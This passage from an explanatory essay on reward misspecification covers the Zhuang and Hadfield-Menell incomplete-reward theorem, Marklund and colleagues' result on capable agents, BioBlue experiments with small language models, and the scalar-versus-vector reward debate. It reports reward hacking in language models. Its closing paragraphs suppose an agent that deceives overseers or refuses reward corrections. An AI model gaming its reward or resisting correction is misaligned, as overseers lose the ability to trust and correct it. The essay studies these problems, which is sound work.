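| −1/*x* − 1/*y* | (5, 5) | 5 | (3.33, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| min(*x*, *y*) | (5, 5) | 5 | (2, 2) | 2 |

Rewards that diminish faster bring the outcome closer to the right one, but no smooth sum gives the right outcome for every budget at both prices. At equal prices and a budget of 10, the agent should stop at (5, 5), so one more unit of either good must add the same reward there. With a budget of 25 and water priced at 4, the agent should again stop at (5, 5), but one more unit of water must add four times as much reward as one more unit of food.

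A designer who tested the square-root reward only at equal prices would find nothing wrong with it.

### Exclusion and skill

If a designer wants an agent to get exactly one of two items, giving a positive reward for each leads the agent to take both if it can. A less skilled agent may do better by accident, by failing to get one of them. Suppose each item has a reward of 1, the agent tries to get both, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The expected return is 2*p*, which always rises with skill. The probability of getting exactly one item is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2 and falls to 0 at *p* = 1.

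As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the return increases from 1 to 1.8, but the designer's expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.18. A perfect agent earns a return of 2 and gives the designer zero utility, yet someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models gain reward in ways their designers did not intend, describes a similar divergence in language models. It cites Gao and others, who found that the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

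### Leaving out an attribute

A different mistake is to leave something people care about out of the reward entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general theorem about such incomplete rewards in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent the attributes from all rising indefinitely. The agent's reward is also continuous and increasing, but it depends on only some of the attributes. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible reward.

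In the paper's example, a company ranks posts for its users and cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and cannot fall below zero. As the agent moves resources to the two rewarded attributes, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The reward rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1.

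Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. For every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The agent then eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

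To see why, pick a level of utility and take the feasible state with the highest reward among those that reach it. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise a rewarded one, which gives a feasible state with a higher reward. This new state must fall below the chosen level of utility, because its reward is higher than that of any feasible state that reaches the level. An agent that keeps approaching the highest feasible reward must therefore end up below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is an incomplete reward that an agent can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

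None of this requires complementarity. Utility in the example is a sum, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds for many additive utilities. It holds whenever costs are also additive, each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute falls towards zero.

### Leaving out only the interaction

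The reward *x* + 0.99*y* includes both food and water, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't cover exclusion either, because it assumes that more of every attribute is better. A designer might discover an omitted attribute by asking what the reward ignores. When only an interaction is missing, a different check is needed, because the reward includes everything the designer cares about but combines it incorrectly.

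A reward that omits an interaction between items can cause unlimited losses. Suppose a padlock with its key is worth 3, every unpaired item is worth −1, and the reward is 1.51 per padlock and 1.49 per key. If each item costs 1 and the agent has 100 to spend, it buys 100 padlocks. They are worth −100, whereas 50 pairs would have been worth 150. The loss grows in proportion to the budget, so with 1,000 to spend, the agent buys padlocks worth −1,000.

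*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that care about all the attributes people do, and gives conditions under which a reward can still be partly or fully catastrophic. In a simpler example from the paper, the possible worlds are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the world with the highest reward is the one people value least. The agent chooses a world at random, favouring high rewards more strongly as optimisation increases. The probabilities fluctuate under weak optimisation, but eventually almost all the probability is on the worst world. Because this reward was constructed to be catastrophic, the example shows that such rewards exist but not how common they are.

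An error in a reward can also be small compared with the damage it causes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, like a padlock without its key, or move on to a terminal goal with a large reward, *M*. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward wrongly includes *M*/20 for each step at the instrumental goal. Staying there forever then gives a higher average reward than pursuing the terminal goal, so the agent never moves on.

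### Correcting the reward along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one remedy in which the agent leaves all the omitted attributes unchanged. The designer sets the reward equal to people's utility with those attributes fixed at their current levels, so any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. The reward still accounts for interactions among the rewarded attributes because it uses the true utility function for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to get an agent to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

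People could also update the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. The safest response to such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise a rewarded one.

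With an efficient agent, people should reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Utility then rises, as long as the agent doesn't change the world too much between updates. In the example where ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, a unit of resources adds about 0.5 to utility if it goes to either of the first two and about 0.07 if it goes to either of the others. The company should therefore reward ad revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, then stop the agent.

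Combining the two remedies achieves more. At each update, the reward covers only the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the agent leaves all other attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

Regular updates can also make up for a missing interaction. If the village has four tonnes of food and two of water, more food is worth nothing and each extra tonne of water is worth 1, so a reward for water alone is correct until the amounts are equal. For the two medicines, someone would have to change the second one's reward from 1 to −1 as soon as the patient had taken the first. A reward with memory makes the same change automatically.

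According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeatedly retraining a language model's reward model on new human feedback slows the growth of the gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward, but each round helps less than the one before.

### When competence makes things worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) generalises the idea that a more skilled agent can do more harm with the same wrong reward. In its model, the designer has a true reward for every outcome, but the agent maximises an approximation of it. The agent knows its environment and always finds the best policy for that approximation. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist because they score outcomes, not how the agent brings them about.

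Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with random controls, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an agent that knows the environment perfectly and maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random reward would do everything it could to rearrange the world to maximise that reward, and the result might look nothing like today's world. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic.

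One paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information, measured in bits, about their preferences. A thousand answers to a fixed list of either-or questions provide at most 1,000 bits. More may be needed partly because items interact. Specifying which bundles drawn from 20 items are acceptable can take over a million bits if the preferences follow no pattern.

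The result covers hand-written rewards and learned ones, including reward models that score a whole history. Adding the missing interaction terms therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the reward is still wrong in some other way. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities instead. They prove that the right limit prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Similarly, the agent that succeeded half the time did best under exclusion.

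The theorem applies to environments where acting aimlessly is safe but optimising an arbitrary goal would be disastrous. Both conditions are plausible for a superintelligent agent with access to the whole economy, but less so for a program that can only fill in a form. In the example of a utility company, a coding agent that takes random actions would struggle even to get a code change accepted, let alone damage the electricity grid.

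### Agents that have to keep a balance

A few experiments have tested agents on goals where they can have too much of something. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) uses small grid worlds with 25 usable squares. In the simplest one, more food is always better. In others, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much, and may also need to drink the right amount or collect both gold and silver coins.

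Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each with three network designs, over 100 trials of about a million steps each. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, had one practice episode and one test episode. The table also shows scores for random actions and for simple rules Pihlakas wrote by hand.

| goal | random actions | best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
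| As much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| The right amount of food | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| The right amounts of food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but they did about as badly as random actions when they had a target amount. The hand-written rules show that the goals were achievable. The scores don't show why the agents failed. A random agent isn't maximising anything, so a similar score doesn't prove that the trained agents were greedily overeating. They may not have learned the task. Missing memory is an unlikely explanation, because the agents could observe their own levels of food and drink. When the map was the same in training and testing, the best score for food alone improved to −72.91, still far below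 the score of the hand-written rules.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and asked two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to manage one or two quantities by choosing numbers. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per task. Both mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent targets, they often did well at first and then kept increasing one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities for about 40 steps but finished with one 227 above a target of 100. In another, it added increasingly large amounts and finished nearly 11,000 above the target.

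In another task, the models divided ten units at each step between two goods with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, then gave everything to the first good from step 11 onwards. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154, whereas an even split would have given 615 of each. Hinting to the models that the goods needed balancing improved their performance but did not prevent such failures.

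These results are suggestive, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose show selected runs and report no overall failure rate. They offer several explanations, including that developers may have trained the models on weighted sums of criteria, which often favour extremes, and that the models may have started to copy their own recent actions. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The models saw a separate reward for each objective, so the task itself did not add the objectives together.

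Neither study tests complementarity directly. Each meal is good until there are too many, which is a kind of exclusion between meals, but a shortage of drink does not make food less valuable in these tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a benchmark with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes, which would be much closer to the purchases of food and water.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They define reward as a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually build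 a company.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) find this example alarming. It reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that scalar rewards cannot account for every aspect of intelligence and that, even if they could, using them to build general AI would be too dangerous.

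The safety argument can be right even if Silver and co-authors are right about intelligence. An agent could become highly intelligent by collecting pebbles and still be disastrous for everyone else. Vamplew and colleagues object that *Reward is Enough* calls for developing general AI without discussing this risk or suggesting a safe reward.

Proponents of vector rewards want designers to give the agent a vector of separate rewards for the main task and for considerations such as safety, and a utility function for weighing them. One advantage is that the agent can adapt quickly when the designer changes the utility function. Suppose an agent has learned how many units of food (*x*) and water (*y*) each purchase brings. If the designer replaces *x* + 0.99*y* with min(*x*, *y*), the agent can immediately switch from 10 units of food and no water to 5 units of each. An agent that has seen only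 the total rewards for these purchases, 10 and 9.95, would have to learn the new rewards from experience.

Vamplew and colleagues also expect vector rewards to make decisions easier to explain and to help an agent recognise unfamiliar trade-offs. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for example, the agent may never have had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, it could then ask a person or shut down safely.

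In a post about the paper, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley write that for some problems in their work on side effects, they found it much harder and slower to tune a single-objective agent to behave safely than a multi-objective one. They admit that vector methods generally need more computation, especially with many objectives, and that researchers have studied them far less. They also recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

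### A wrong reward or a scalar one

The most direct reply to Vamplew and colleagues is that these failures come from using the wrong reward, not from using a scalar one. An agent rewarded with min(*x*, *y*) buys the right amounts of food and water at every price and budget, and that reward is a single number. The pebble reward is dangerous because it never stops growing, but a scalar reward can level off or fall.

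*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewards of this kind for behaviours that are good in moderation. For an office worker who needs five paperclips, each paperclip up to the fifth adds less than the one before, and any beyond the fifth do harm. But the algorithm sets a limit for each behaviour separately, so it would not detect two behaviours that are harmful only in combination.

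A scalar reward can let the relative value of food and water change with an animal's needs. Vamplew and colleagues take such changes as evidence against a single objective, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. However, they also occur under the homeostatic reward, a scalar reward for bringing an animal closer to its targets. Under this reward, eating is valuable to a hungry agent and harmful to a full one. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves for continuous time that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted total of future distance from the targets.

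Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that when objectives are combined non-linearly before the agent sees them, and the utility depends on whether an episode's total reaches some threshold, the agent has to receive zero reward until the episode ends. That delay makes learning slow, but it isn't necessary, because a telescoping reward based on the running totals can give the agent feedback earlier.

Vector rewards can also be wrong. A designer might give the agent separate amounts for food (*x*) and water (*y*) but tell it to maximise √*x* + √*y*, and it would still buy 8 units of food and 0.5 of water when water costs 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies to a vector that leaves out the community's well-being, because the agent's utility can be any continuous, increasing function of the attributes the vector includes. The language models in *BioBlue* neglected one of two objectives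 even though they received a separate reward for each.

The best argument for vector rewards is therefore that they make mistakes easier to find and correct. Someone who sees the separate amounts will notice that the village has ten tonnes of food and no water, whereas a total reward of 10 looks like a success. A designer could get part of this benefit by recording the separate amounts while training the agent on a scalar reward, but the agent would still have to relearn its behaviour after every correction.

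Corrections also require people to notice the problem in time and the agent to accept the change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume both when they let people update the reward. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, and that multiple objectives would not guarantee control over it.
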